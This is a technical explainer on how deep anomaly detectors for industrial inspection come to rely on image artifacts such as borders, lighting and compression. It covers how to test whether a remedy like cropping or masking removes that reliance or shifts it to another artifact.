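# Removing artifact reliance from deep anomaly detectors

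## How an anomaly detector comes to depend on artifacts

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that depart from the normal, such as a cracked bottle on a production line, a fraudulent payment, or a scan with a tumour in it. Real anomalies are usually rare and too varied for anyone to collect a representative set in advance. Most systems therefore learn from normal examples alone and flag whatever departs from them. Deep anomaly detectors use a neural network for this. Some train the network on the normal examples, and others use one that already extracts useful features from photographs.

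A photograph of a flawless bottle can differ from earlier photographs because somebody replaced a lamp, moved the camera or changed the software that shrinks the image. Artifacts are image properties like these, which come from how an image was captured, processed or collected and carry no information about whether the object is defective. A detector relies on an artifact if its output changes when the artifact changes and the object does not. Much of the literature calls this the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended gestures from the people around it.

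### Scores, thresholds and errors

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines normality as a probability distribution over inputs, and an anomaly as an input whose probability density under that distribution is at or below some cut-off. Nobody knows this distribution for photographs, so a detector computes an anomaly score $o(x)$ instead, which should be higher the less normal the input $x$ is. The operator picks a threshold above which the system raises an alarm.

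A detector makes an error when a normal input scores above the threshold (a false alarm) or an anomalous input scores below it (a miss). The share of anomalous inputs it misses is its false negative rate. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and the right balance depends on how harmful each error is. In a worked example on thyroid disease, Ruff and colleagues accepted a false alarm rate of 14.8% to eliminate misses, since a healthy patient who is flagged can take a second test.

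Researchers who want to compare detectors without fixing a threshold mostly report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many papers write it as a percentage. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score fell by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but a factory that kept its old threshold would start to miss defects.

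### The detector families

Most of the detectors in this field belong to a few families, which differ in what they measure distance from.

- A nearest-neighbour detector stores normal examples $u_j$ and scores an input by its distance to the closest: $o(x)=\min_j \lVert x-u_j\rVert^2$. Replacing the minimum with a soft one, which also gives some weight to the other neighbours, yields the score of a kernel density estimator, a classical statistical model of where normal data lie.
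- A patch-memory detector does the same with features of small image regions, $\phi_k(x)$ for region $k$, and reports the worst region: $o(x)=\max_k \min_i \lVert \phi_k(x)-u_i\rVert$. The standard case is PatchCore, with which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD, the usual industrial benchmark, which has 15 product categories and defects outlined pixel by pixel.
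- A reconstruction detector trains a network $r$ to reproduce normal inputs and scores the error: $o(x)=\lVert r(x)-x\rVert^2$. The classic version is the autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it.
- A teacher-student detector is a reconstruction detector that works on features. A student network learns to reproduce the features of a fixed teacher on normal data, and the score is the worst mismatch over image positions $p$: $o(x)=\max_p\,[1-\cos(T_p(x),S_p(x))]$.
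- A one-class detector trains a network $\phi$ to map normal data close to a single point $c$, and the distance from that point is the score: $o(x)=\lVert \phi(x)-c\rVert^2$.

None of these formulas accounts for whether a difference matters. A scratch and a dimmer lamp both add to the distance, and Ruff and colleagues warn that noise or irrelevant features can dominate a distance and mask the anomaly altogether. The training data and the detector's design determine how much an artifact contributes.

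### Reliance that comes from the data

The best-known example of the first comes from supervised classification, where a model trains on labelled examples of every class. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, have a source tag, a kind of watermark, in the lower left corner. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that one classifier recognised horses mainly by this tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture significantly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the predictions of a deep network that they fine-tuned on the same pictures.

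Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, extended the case to anomaly detection. Their one-class detector outputs a coarse grid of numbers, each computed from a limited region of the image. The anomaly score is the sum over the grid, so the grid shows which regions the score comes from. They trained the detector with images from ImageNet, a very large general photo collection, as normal and the PASCAL VOC horses as anomalies. The training loss is $m$, the average grid value, for a normal image and $-\log(1-e^{-m})$ for an anomalous one. The second expression grows without limit as $m$ approaches zero, so training favors any feature that raises the grid values on horse pictures and leaves them low elsewhere.

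On pictures with the watermark, the detector gave its highest scores to the lower left corner and low scores to the rest of the picture. On others, it gave its highest scores to bars, grids and fences, since many of the photographs show horses jumping over bars or standing in fenced fields. The horse itself did not score highest in either case, as it would have if the detector had learned what a horse looks like. Watermarks and fences separated the two sets of training images well, and nothing in the training objective marked them as unwanted.

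The experiment is limited as evidence about ordinary detectors. It shows a handful of heatmaps and doesn't count how often the fault occurs. More importantly, the detector trained on labelled anomalies, which makes it close to a supervised classifier. A detector trained only on normal images has no anomalies to compare them with, so it cannot learn that a watermark goes with anomalies unless outside images are used as stand-in anomalies. It can still learn to treat the lighting, camera position and background of its training images as part of being normal, because if these never vary in training, it has no evidence that they can vary in normal images.

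### Reliance that comes from the detector's structure

The two PASCAL VOC classifiers trained on the same pictures, but only one of them depended on the tag, which suggests that data cannot be the whole explanation. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* that the structure of the detector is the main cause in anomaly detection. They trained a kernel density estimator, an autoencoder and a deep one-class detector on each category of MVTec AD, and on handwritten digits with artificial corruptions. For each detector, they computed attribution maps, which divide the anomaly score among the pixels that produced it, and measured how well the maps overlapped with the true defect, using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. A detector with a high AUROC but a low overlap ranks the images correctly using the wrong pixels.

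The density estimator did its best work on wood, with an AUROC of 94.7%, while its overlap with the defects was only about 0.32. The maps showed the vertical stripes of the grain all over the plank and comparatively little of the small holes that were the actual defects. Kauffmann and colleagues trace this to a property of spaces with very many dimensions, such as the space of all images, where the distances between different pairs of points come out nearly equal. The score is a soft minimum over the squared distances $d_j=\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2$ to the $N$ training images, and with $\bar d$ for their average it can be written as

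$$o(x)=\bar d-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(-\gamma(d_j-\bar d)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how sharply the closest neighbours count. If all the $d_j$ lie near $\bar d$, each exponential is approximately $1-\gamma(d_j-\bar d)$. The deviations from the average cancel in the sum, which leaves $N$, and the score reduces to $\bar d-\log(N)/\gamma$. The average squared distance to a set of points, in turn, equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant, so

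$$o(x)\approx\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2+\text{constant}.$$

In effect, the detector compares a new plank with the average of all normal planks instead of finding the most similar one. Grain falls in a different place on every plank, so it blurs out in the average. Every plank therefore differs from the average along every stripe, and a small hole adds very little to that difference.

The autoencoder's score can reflect normal details that are hard to reproduce rather than the defect. The score is meaningful only if the reconstruction $r(x)$ of a defective object looks like a normal object, so that the difference $r(x)-x$ is the defect, but nothing guarantees this. For an input unlike the training data, the reconstruction can be far from any normal image, and the difference then has no useful relation to the defect. In one example, a bottle photographed from above had a large contamination in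 the middle. The autoencoder reproduced the contamination more easily than some normal fine detail around the outer edge, so the score came mostly from the edge. The AUROC for bottles was still 95.0%.

Deep one-class detectors are more sensitive to the features that their feature network emphasizes. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a detector on MVTec AD that took its features from a network trained for image classification. Such networks amplify some features, compress others and pool over neighbouring positions. This helps a classifier ignore irrelevant variation, but it can suppress the direction in feature space in which a defect would show. On zipper images, the detector reached an AUROC of 92.4% with an overlap below 0.2. In the example shown, the score came mostly from the border between the fabric and the white background, though the defect was an opening in the middle of the zipper.

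These results give some support to blaming structure over data, because the three detectors trained on the same normal images and went wrong in different places, each in a way that its formula helps to explain. But the explanations for the autoencoder and the one-class detector are plausible readings of a few maps, without a derivation like the one for the density estimator. Ruff and colleagues also attributed the density estimator's high AUROC on the same wood images to a spurious correlation in the test set between the stripes and the defects. This is compatible with the structural account, since structure explains why the score depends on grain, and the chance correlation in the test images explains why that dependence produced a high AUROC.

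Grain and bottle edges belong to the object, not to the way it was photographed, so they are not artifacts in the strict sense. The zipper's background is closer to being one. The derivation for the density estimator still applies to artifacts, because a change in brightness or fine noise over the whole picture moves an image away from the average just as grain does.

Recent papers on reconstruction detectors also describe a different fault, called an "identity shortcut" or "identical shortcut". Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *BoRAD*, use the term for a network that learns to copy its input, defects included, so that the reconstruction error of a defective object shrinks towards that of a good one. The problem is worst when a single model has to cover many product categories. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutBreaker*, counter it with a narrow middle layer, because a network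 that passes $d$-dimensional features through fewer than $d$ dimensions cannot reproduce every possible input exactly. A network that copied perfectly would give every image a score of zero, so it would rely on no artifacts but also find no defects. Preventing copying need not remove artifact reliance, and a narrower middle layer might even leave more normal edges badly reproduced. On shortcut learning in the ordinary sense, Hoang and colleagues make the related point that compressing what a network retains does not remove a misleading feature if that feature is the easiest one to keep.

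### New artifacts and vanished artifacts

Reliance on an artifact can go unnoticed for as long as the artifact stays as it was. What happens when it changes depends on the direction of the change, and a nearest-neighbour detector shows why. Suppose an image splits cleanly into an object part $s$ and an artifact part $a$ that do not overlap, for instance because they occupy different spatial frequencies. The squared distance to a stored image $u$ is then

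$$\lVert x-u\rVert^2=\lVert s_x-s_u\rVert^2+\lVert a_x-a_u\rVert^2.$$

If the artifact was the same in all the normal images, the last term was zero when the operator set the threshold. A new artifact makes that term positive for every incoming image, so good products start to score above the threshold.

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, measured this kind of harm on MVTec LOCO, a benchmark of products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They randomly gave each test image one of seven treatments: no change, darkening by 20, 40 or 60%, or shrinking the content by 5, 10 or 15% and filling in the margins. None of these changes which parts the product has. Four detectors that score at least partly by distance from normal data lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points of AUROC. The two best on unaltered images, CSAD and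 SALAD, fell from 97.7% to 68.1% and from 96.4% to 62.3%. At the strongest settings, both scored most normal images higher than the median real anomaly in unaltered images, so a threshold that caught half of those anomalies would also have rejected most of the good products.

SALAD and CSAD lost points for different reasons. Of the 34.1 points SALAD lost, 23.3 were lost only because the test set mixed lighting and zoom conditions whose scores were no longer comparable. Using a separate threshold for each condition could recover much of that. CSAD lost 22.7 of its 29.6 points even when all the images shared one condition, because it had become worse at telling defective products from good ones when both were darkened or shrunken. Changing the threshold can't fix that. The darkening and shrinking were simulated, and Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in a factory, where poor light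 also brings sensor noise and uneven illumination.

An artifact that disappears from new images has the opposite effect and lowers anomaly scores. Fine noise differs from one image to the next, so it adds to the distance even between normal images, and the operator's threshold already allows for this. If new images lack the noise, its contribution to the distance shrinks, by half if the noise in different images is independent and equally strong. Every score drops, and a defect that used to score slightly above the threshold now passes as normal. This can happen when image quality improves. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the false negative rate of a nearest-neighbour detector rose from 4% to 26% after a smoother resizing method removed fine noise from the images. Missed defects are harder for an inspector to notice than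 a run of false alarms, because the defective items continue down the production line.

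## Testing whether a remedy removed the artifact or moved the reliance

An operator who finds that a detector responds to image borders will probably crop them off, refit the detector and measure the AUROC again. Even if the AUROC has not changed, the detector's scores may still depend on compression or lighting, perhaps more than before. An unchanged AUROC is therefore not enough to show that the problem is gone or that the detector is as good as it was.

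A remedy can have three outcomes. Removal means the score no longer changes when the artifact changes. Residual reliance means the score still changes with an artifact, either because the remedy only partly worked or because the detector also relied on another artifact that the remedy didn't address. Displacement means the detector relies more on some other artifact than before. These outcomes can occur together. For example, one crop could remove the border, leave the effect of lighting unchanged and increase the effect of compression.

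### Why the AUROC cannot tell them apart

Suppose a detector's score is $3B+2J+D$, where $B$ is 1 if the image has a dark border, $J$ is 1 if it shows heavy JPEG compression, and $D$ is 1 if the product has a defect. Suppose also that all the defective products in the test set, and none of the normal ones, were photographed with an old camera that adds the border and compresses heavily. Every defective image then scores 6 and every normal one 0, so the AUROC is 1.0. Cropping off the border changes the scores to 3 and 0, which leaves the AUROC at 1.0. It would still be 1.0 without the $D$ term.

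A more informative test set contains all eight combinations of $B$, $J$ and $D$ equally often. Normal images now score 0, 2, 3 or 5, and defective ones 1, 3, 4 or 6. The defective image scores higher in ten of the 16 possible pairs and ties in one, which gives an AUROC of 10.5/16, or 0.66. After cropping, normal images score 0 or 2 and defective ones 1 or 3. The defective image then scores higher in three of the four pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. The AUROC reaches 1.0 only if the remedy also removes the effect of compression.

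If refitting the detector on cropped images raises the weight of $J$ from 2 to 4, normal images score 0 or 4 and defective ones score 1 or 5. The defective image again scores higher in three out of four pairs.

| Detector | Score | AUROC, artifacts accompany defects | AUROC, all combinations equal | Score change when $B$ is swapped | Score change when $J$ is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $3B+2J+D$ | 1.0 | 0.66 | 3 | 2 |
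| Border cropped | $2J+D$ | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 |
| Border cropped, refitted | $4J+D$ | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 |
| Both artifacts removed | $D$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The balanced test set reveals the residual reliance on compression but not the displacement. Once compression outweighs a defect, giving compression more weight does not change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. A weight below 1 would also go undetected. For example, the score $0.5J+D$ has a balanced AUROC of 1.0, although compression changes it half as much as a defect does. This is harmless here, but it would cause errors if some defects were fainter than others.

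### Swapping the artifact

The last two columns of the table are the result of a swap test. The tester takes a set of images, makes a copy of each in which only one artifact differs, scores both versions and averages the change:

$$R_a=\frac{1}{n\,s}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|o(x_i^{a})-o(x_i)\big|$$

Here $x_i^{a}$ is image $i$ with artifact $a$ changed, and $s$ is a unit of measurement, such as the average amount by which a defect raises the score. The unit is needed because refitting can stretch the whole scale. For example, the scores $4J+2D$ and $2J+D$ rank images identically, but swapping $J$ changes the first score by twice as much. To detect displacement, the tester has to run the swap for every suspected artifact, both before and after the remedy. Changing the resizing method, which made Kauffmann and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector miss more defects, was a swap of this kind applied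 to a whole test set.

Measuring the score is better than counting how many alarms switch on or off. In the worked example, an image with both artifacts scores at least 5, so with an alarm threshold of 1.5, removing either artifact leaves the alarm on. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports the same problem in classifiers trained on pictures of cats and dogs with eight added shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but have nothing to do with the animal. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the predicted class, because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcut in three of five training runs, while a test that measured how much the classifier's output changed found all eight.

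A swap also needs a control, since almost any edit changes the score slightly. One option is a placebo edit, which performs the same operation as a real edit without changing the suspected shortcut, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. In Alavi's experiments, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits when the baseline was simple pixel changes, and none when the baseline was placebos. Generative models can also fail to make the requested edit. In Alavi's study, only 14 to 43% of the edits accepted by an automatic checker changed the type of background. A small score change after such an edit may be weak evidence about the detector.

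Some swaps also affect the defect. Heavy compression can erase a fine scratch, for example, and a lower score is then correct. To check for this in nearest-neighbour detectors, *Renormaly* (2026) rebuilds the store of examples with 16 normal images taken under the changed conditions and leaves the rest of the detector unchanged. It also adds 16 extra normal images to the original store, so that more data cannot explain any gain. If the lost AUROC comes back, the mismatch between new images and old references caused the loss. If the loss remains, the defects may have become harder to see.

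The swap test comes closest to the definition of reliance, but it covers only artifacts somebody thought of. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that evaluations in the field generally have this limitation, since they mostly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, while removing those can lead the model to exploit unknown ones.

### Blanking out the object

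Another test doesn't require a list of suspected artifacts. The tester covers the object in every test image, scores what is left and computes the AUROC with the original labels. Whatever still separates defective from normal images must lie outside the object. In the worked example, the score without the object is $3B+2J$, and its AUROC on the original test set is 1.0. After cropping, the score is $2J$ and the AUROC is still 1.0, so something other than the border also separates the defective images from the normal ones. On the balanced set, the AUROC would be 0.5 whatever the weights, because the artifacts no longer accompany the defects. The test is therefore useful only on data where artifacts and defects are correlated.

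Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran the equivalent test on a classifier in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They pasted all the birds in their training set onto a sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The classifier then reached 97% accuracy on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them.

The blanked images also test an anomaly detector directly. A picture of a conveyor belt with no bottle on it is abnormal, so it should score high. If it scores low, the detector is treating the background as enough evidence that the image is normal. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) examined a related failure in classifiers that have to recognise inputs from outside their training classes. Some of the test inputs contained the familiar surroundings but none of the objects. Detection got worse as the correlation between surroundings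 and labels in the training data got stronger. These classifiers were trained on labelled classes, so the result only suggests what a detector trained on normal images alone might do.

The patch covering the object can spoil the test. A grey rectangle is unlike anything in the normal data, and a patch-memory detector, which reports its worst region, may score only the rectangle. All the blanked images then get similar scores and the AUROC falls to about 0.5, falsely suggesting that the reliance is gone. A photograph of the empty scene is a better fill where one exists. The covered area must also be the same for normal and defective images, or its shape will reveal which are defective. Compression and sensor noise affect the object as much as its surroundings, so blanking the object removes part of the evidence for them.

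### Predicting the artifact from the features

Many remedies are meant to remove information about the artifact from a detector's features. To check this, the tester trains a small classifier to predict from the features whether the artifact is present, and measures its accuracy on new images. Defects should be equally common with and without the artifact, since otherwise the classifier could beat chance by recognising defects. Chance-level accuracy is good evidence of removal, though a more powerful classifier might still detect the artifact.

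High accuracy in predicting an artifact from the features is harder to interpret, because the features can carry information that the score ignores. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network classified birds in photographs where both the background and a watermark usually matched the label. Retraining only the network's last layer on edited images raised classification accuracy on the least favourable combination of background and watermark from 66.5% to 95.7%. The features feeding that layer did not change, so a classifier predicting the background from them would have done equally well before and after.

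Nearest-neighbour detectors have no trained last layer that could learn to ignore a feature. The more a feature differs, the more it adds to the distance, so information about the artifact is more likely to affect the score. But a classifier can still detect the artifact from a difference far too small to matter in the distance.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) narrows this gap for classifiers. It finds the direction in feature space that separates images with the artifact from images without it, then computes how the model's output changes along that direction. The same calculation would work for a differentiable anomaly score. Operators who have labels for a nuisance such as camera or pose can also count false alarms on pseudo-anomalies, which are normal images that look unusual only because of that nuisance.

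### Comparing attribution maps with outlined defects

Attribution maps offer a way to look for reliance without editing any images. Kauffmann and colleagues, in their comparison of three detectors on MVTec AD, turned the agreement between maps and outlined defects into a single number:

$$\text{Clever Hans score}=\text{detection accuracy}-\text{explanation accuracy}$$

Detection accuracy is the AUROC, and explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between map and outline, with both on a scale of 0 to 100. The three highest values for each detector were these, with explanation accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

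| Detector | Category | AUROC | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 11.6 | 75.3 |
| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 8.2 | 66.4 |
| Autoencoder | Wood | 88.5 | 23.7 | 64.8 |
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
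| Kernel density | Grid | 71.7 | 10.3 | 61.4 |
| Kernel density | Zipper | 61.4 | 7.7 | 53.7 |

The difference between AUROC and map agreement can mislead as a test of a remedy. The density estimator's maps for zippers agree with the defects least of all, yet this row has the lowest Clever Hans score because its AUROC is also poor. A remedy that damaged detection and left the maps unchanged would therefore seem to reduce the problem. Reporting AUROC and map agreement separately is safer.

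Agreement can also be low when a detector uses only pixels from the defect. If a map evenly highlights a fraction $f$ of the defect's pixels and nothing else, its cosine similarity with the full outline is $\sqrt{f}$. A detector that responds only to a quarter of a scratch gets 0.5, and one that responds only to a twenty-fifth of it gets 0.2, which is about the value in the toothbrush row.

High agreement can also mislead if defects tend to occur in the same place. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, compared the image regions behind each alarm with the outline of the actual defect and with outlines from other images. The difference between the two overlap rates shows how far the detector responds to the defect in the image. Deng tested PatchCore and two other feature-based detectors on 120 images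 of small production defects, taken with three optical methods. Of 378 alarms, 230 overlapped the actual defect. But in eight of the nine combinations of detector and optical method, the overlap was not clearly better than with outlines from other images. In one of these eight, it was 68.7% with the right outlines and 68.0% with the wrong ones.

The raw overlap was therefore almost worthless as evidence in those eight cases. The result does not prove that the detectors used artifacts, because a perfect detector would also do equally well with the wrong outlines if every defect sat in the middle of the image. The control produced a clearer result on a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, where two patch-memory detectors overlapped the right outlines in 26.0% and 30.1% of defective images and the wrong ones in only 5.8% and 6.9%.

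When defects are outlined, the tester knows where the map should point. Often there are no outlines, and someone has to notice from the maps that something is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works for classifiers. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the images of one class. They then used a swap test to determine which models relied on the addition. They called a model spurious if adding it moved more than 85% of the eligible images into that class, and normal if every addition they tested moved fewer than 10%.

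They then used an index of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical, to compare the attribution maps of both kinds of model with an ideal map that marks only the tag. When the image contained the tag, the maps of spurious models scored between 0.47 and 0.88, but those of normal models scored almost as high, between 0.41 and 0.81. For dog breeds, the simplest method scored 0.71 on the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 on the one that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

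When the images contained no tag, the maps of spurious and normal models had similarities between 0.32 and 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps would not alert anyone to an unknown tag. The lower values leave some doubt about this, because a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak by their rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. Their experiment with 200 participants tested more directly whether people would see a fault. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those not warned about artifacts gave the spurious model a median of 4 without any explanation and 3 with attribution maps, so the maps made them more hesitant but did not lead them to reject it. With a warning, the median for attribution maps was still 3. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had both a warning and TCAV results.

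Compression, lighting and resizing noise are more like the blur than the tag, because they have no outline on an attribution map. These maps are therefore better for confirming a suspicion about a border or a label than for discovering an artifact that covers the whole image. They are also no longer an independent check if the remedy used the same maps to train the detector.

### Whether suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

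The best-known evidence for displacement comes from classifiers. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a dataset for telling city cars from country cars. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a city or country background, with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object. The test set contains every combination equally often. The "background gap" is the difference between accuracy on pictures where only the background is misleading and accuracy on pictures mixed in the training proportions. The "object gap" is the same difference when only the second object is misleading.

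Standard training gave a background gap of about −15 points and an object gap of about −11. Li and colleagues then applied four methods that use labels to suppress a known shortcut. With labels for the background only, the background gap shrank or vanished, but the object gap grew to between −13.6 and −36.4. With labels for the object only, the background gap grew to between −19.1 and −60.2. Methods that guess the shortcut from a partly trained model had the same problem. The network learned the background first, so guessing after one pass through the data suppressed the background and widened the object gap, while guessing after two passes suppressed the object and widened the background gap.

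When all four methods had labels for both shortcuts, both gaps shrank. Li and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, reduced the gaps to −2.1 and −2.7. It needs no labels on individual images, but the developer must know in advance which shortcuts exist.

Li and colleagues interpret the widening gaps as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi offers an explanation in which the reliance does not change. Suppose a car contributes 2 points towards the right answer, a matching background 2 and a matching object 3. If only the object is misleading, the total is $2+2-3=1$ and the classifier is right. Once it ignores the background, the total is $2-3=-1$ and it is wrong. The object's weight is 3 in both cases, and the classifier fails because it has lost the accidental support of the background.

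Alavi proves that this happens in a simple linear model with independent shortcuts, and tests the idea on deep networks with four artificial shortcuts, one of them an image border. Suppressing a helpful shortcut while another was still misleading lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. Predictions based on lost support correlated with the observed changes at 0.85. The theory also implies that accuracy should not fall where every shortcut is misleading. The UrbanCars results are consistent with this, since the gap on pictures where both shortcuts mislead shrank in all eight experiments with labels for one shortcut.

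The UrbanCars gaps neither establish displacement nor rule it out. The extreme value of −60.2 came from a method that discards most of the training images to balance the groups, which could make a network rely on easy cues. Li and colleagues also ran something closer to a swap test. They took ordinary photographs and added a watermark that many classifiers associate with cardboard boxes. In classifiers trained against texture or background shortcuts, the watermark raised accuracy on real boxes by 36 points, compared with 30 without that training. The test set has 50 box pictures, so the difference is three pictures.

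No published study appears to have repeated these experiments on anomaly detectors by removing one artifact and using swaps to measure whether the score then depends more on another. The implications of the classifier results depend on the type of detector. Autoencoders, student networks and one-class networks are retrained after a remedy, so their weights can shift as in the worked example. A nearest-neighbour detector on fixed features has no weights to shift, and if artifacts contribute separately to its distance, removing one doesn't change the contributions of the others.

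A patch-memory detector can show displacement without retraining, because its score comes only from the worst region. Suppose the score is the largest of $3B$, $2J$ and $D$. An image with a border scores 3 whether or not it is compressed. Once the border is cropped out, adding or removing compression changes a normal product's score by 2. An operator who tested for compression only on images with borders would have found no reliance on it.

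## Cropping images and masking borders and backgrounds

When an artifact occupies a known part of the image, such as a dark border or a conveyor belt, an operator can exclude that part in four ways. Cropping removes the pixels before the detector runs. Filling keeps the image's size but overwrites the unwanted pixels with a constant, usually black. A detector that works on patches can compute features for the whole image and then drop the background features. Any detector that produces a map of anomaly scores can set the map to zero outside the object before reducing it to a single score.

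The later cropping or masking happens, the more the unwanted pixels have already affected what remains. Neither reduces compression, lighting or resizing noise on the object itself.

### Cropping the image

PatchCore's published results already include a crop. Roth and colleagues followed earlier papers in shrinking every MVTec AD image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeping only the central 224 by 224. That removes a strip 16 pixels wide along each side and keeps

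$$\left(\frac{224}{256}\right)^2\approx 0.766$$

of the area, or 77%.

Cropping removes an artifact most cleanly, because pixels that never enter the network cannot affect the score. But it also hides any defect in the cropped strip. If small defects were equally likely to occur anywhere in the picture, 23.4% of them would fall in the strip, and the detector could rank those products no better than chance. Even if it ranked every other defect perfectly, its AUROC would be $0.766\times1+0.234\times0.5\approx0.88$.

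Batzner, Heckler and König (2023) report in *EfficientAD* that 99.9% of the defects in MVTec AD lie at least partly inside the crop. They still turned cropping off in their own comparison, because real defects can occur outside the crop and because fitting a crop to the benchmark uses knowledge of the test defects. Without cropping, PatchCore still reached an AUROC of 98.7%, and 99.3% as an ensemble. Other papers kept the crop. *ReConPatch* (2023) gives results for images cropped from 256 to 224 pixels, 366 to 320 and 512 to 480, which keeps 77, 76 and 88% of the area. Its best result, 99.72%, comes from the 480-pixel crop. Published MVTec AD results therefore don't all cover the same part of the image, and they provide little evidence of how many defects a crop would miss on a product whose edges chip.

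Cropping also moves the edge of the image inward. Convolutional networks usually pad the edge with zeros, so features there differ from those in the middle regardless of what the image shows. This does little harm if the operator crops the normal examples the same way, because the stored features then contain the same pattern.

Some systems crop around the object instead of the centre of the image. In *Quality Inspection of Printed Circuit Board Pin Insertion via Semantic Segmentation* (2026), one network finds the pin nests on a circuit board, and PatchCore inspects each crop. PatchCore's normal examples were 108 crops cut by hand, while the 148 normal test crops were cut automatically. Any systematic difference between the two sets, such as a slightly wider margin, would be a new artifact. The evaluation also excluded invalid and unclear crops, so it measures PatchCore on usable crops rather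 than the whole system, where a badly placed crop can hide a bent pin.

### Filling pixels with a constant

Filling the background with a single colour removes its texture but can strengthen the edge around the object. The simplest edge filter in a convolutional network computes the difference between neighbouring pixels, $f_i=x_{i+1}-x_i$. If a bottle has a brightness of 0.7 and the belt behind it 0.6, the filter's output at the outline has a magnitude of 0.1. Painting the belt black raises this to 0.7.

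A detector fitted to unmasked images has no mask outlines among its normal examples. In a patch-memory detector, the outline can hide a defect, just as a grey rectangle can spoil the blanking test. If the outline is 0.5 from the nearest stored feature and a scratch is 0.3 from it, a good product and a scratched one both score 0.5, so no threshold can separate them.

The operator therefore has to mask the normal examples too and refit the detector. The mask's outline then counts as normal, as long as the masks on new images have similar shapes. Filling the masked area with the average background colour instead of black weakens the new edge, but not reliably where the background varies.

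The placebo edit for a filled region is to fill the same shape in a harmless place. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) applies this control to models that answer questions about X-rays. It uses 452 cases in which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. For each case, one test image has the box blacked out, and two others have a black rectangle of the same size, one in a far corner and one at the mirror-image position. In 11 cases with wide boxes, the corner rectangle still covered between 0.7 and 25.3% of the finding's box, so even that placement was not always harmless.

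### Dropping or weakening background features

A convolutional layer computes each feature from a small window of the layer below, so the region of the image that can influence a feature grows with every layer. The width of this region, called the receptive field, is

$$r=1+\sum_{l}(k_l-1)\prod_{i<l}s_i,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the step between neighbouring outputs of layer $i$. Three layers with filters three pixels wide and steps of two already cover $1+2+4+8=15$ pixels. Dropping the features at background positions does not remove the background from the features next to them.

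Batzner and colleagues measured how strongly each pixel affects a single feature at the centre of the image. In the pretrained networks that PatchCore uses, the feature depended on distant parts of the image. They designed a smaller network in which each feature depends only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the background cannot affect any feature centred more than 16 pixels inside the object. Removing the remaining background influence would mean also discarding a 16-pixel ring along the inside of the outline. On a round object 200 pixels across, this ring makes up $1-(84/100)^2\approx29\%$ of the area, and it is where chips occur. Even then, the background still affects the complete EfficientAD detector, because it adds an autoencoder that processes the whole image.

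*AnomalyDINO* (Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), a patch-memory detector that can work from a single normal image, drops background patches. It uses DINOv2, a pretrained transformer that produces one feature for every patch of 14 by 14 pixels. It finds the object by applying a threshold along the direction in which the patch features vary most, then widens the resulting mask and closes small holes. Every patch in a transformer can exchange information with every other, so the remaining features can still carry information about the background.

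In one of their examples, a picture of defective capsules from VisA, another industrial benchmark, has specks in the background. The detector flagged the picture because of the specks when no mask was used, but with a mask the high scores moved to the defect. An AUROC would have counted both results as correct.

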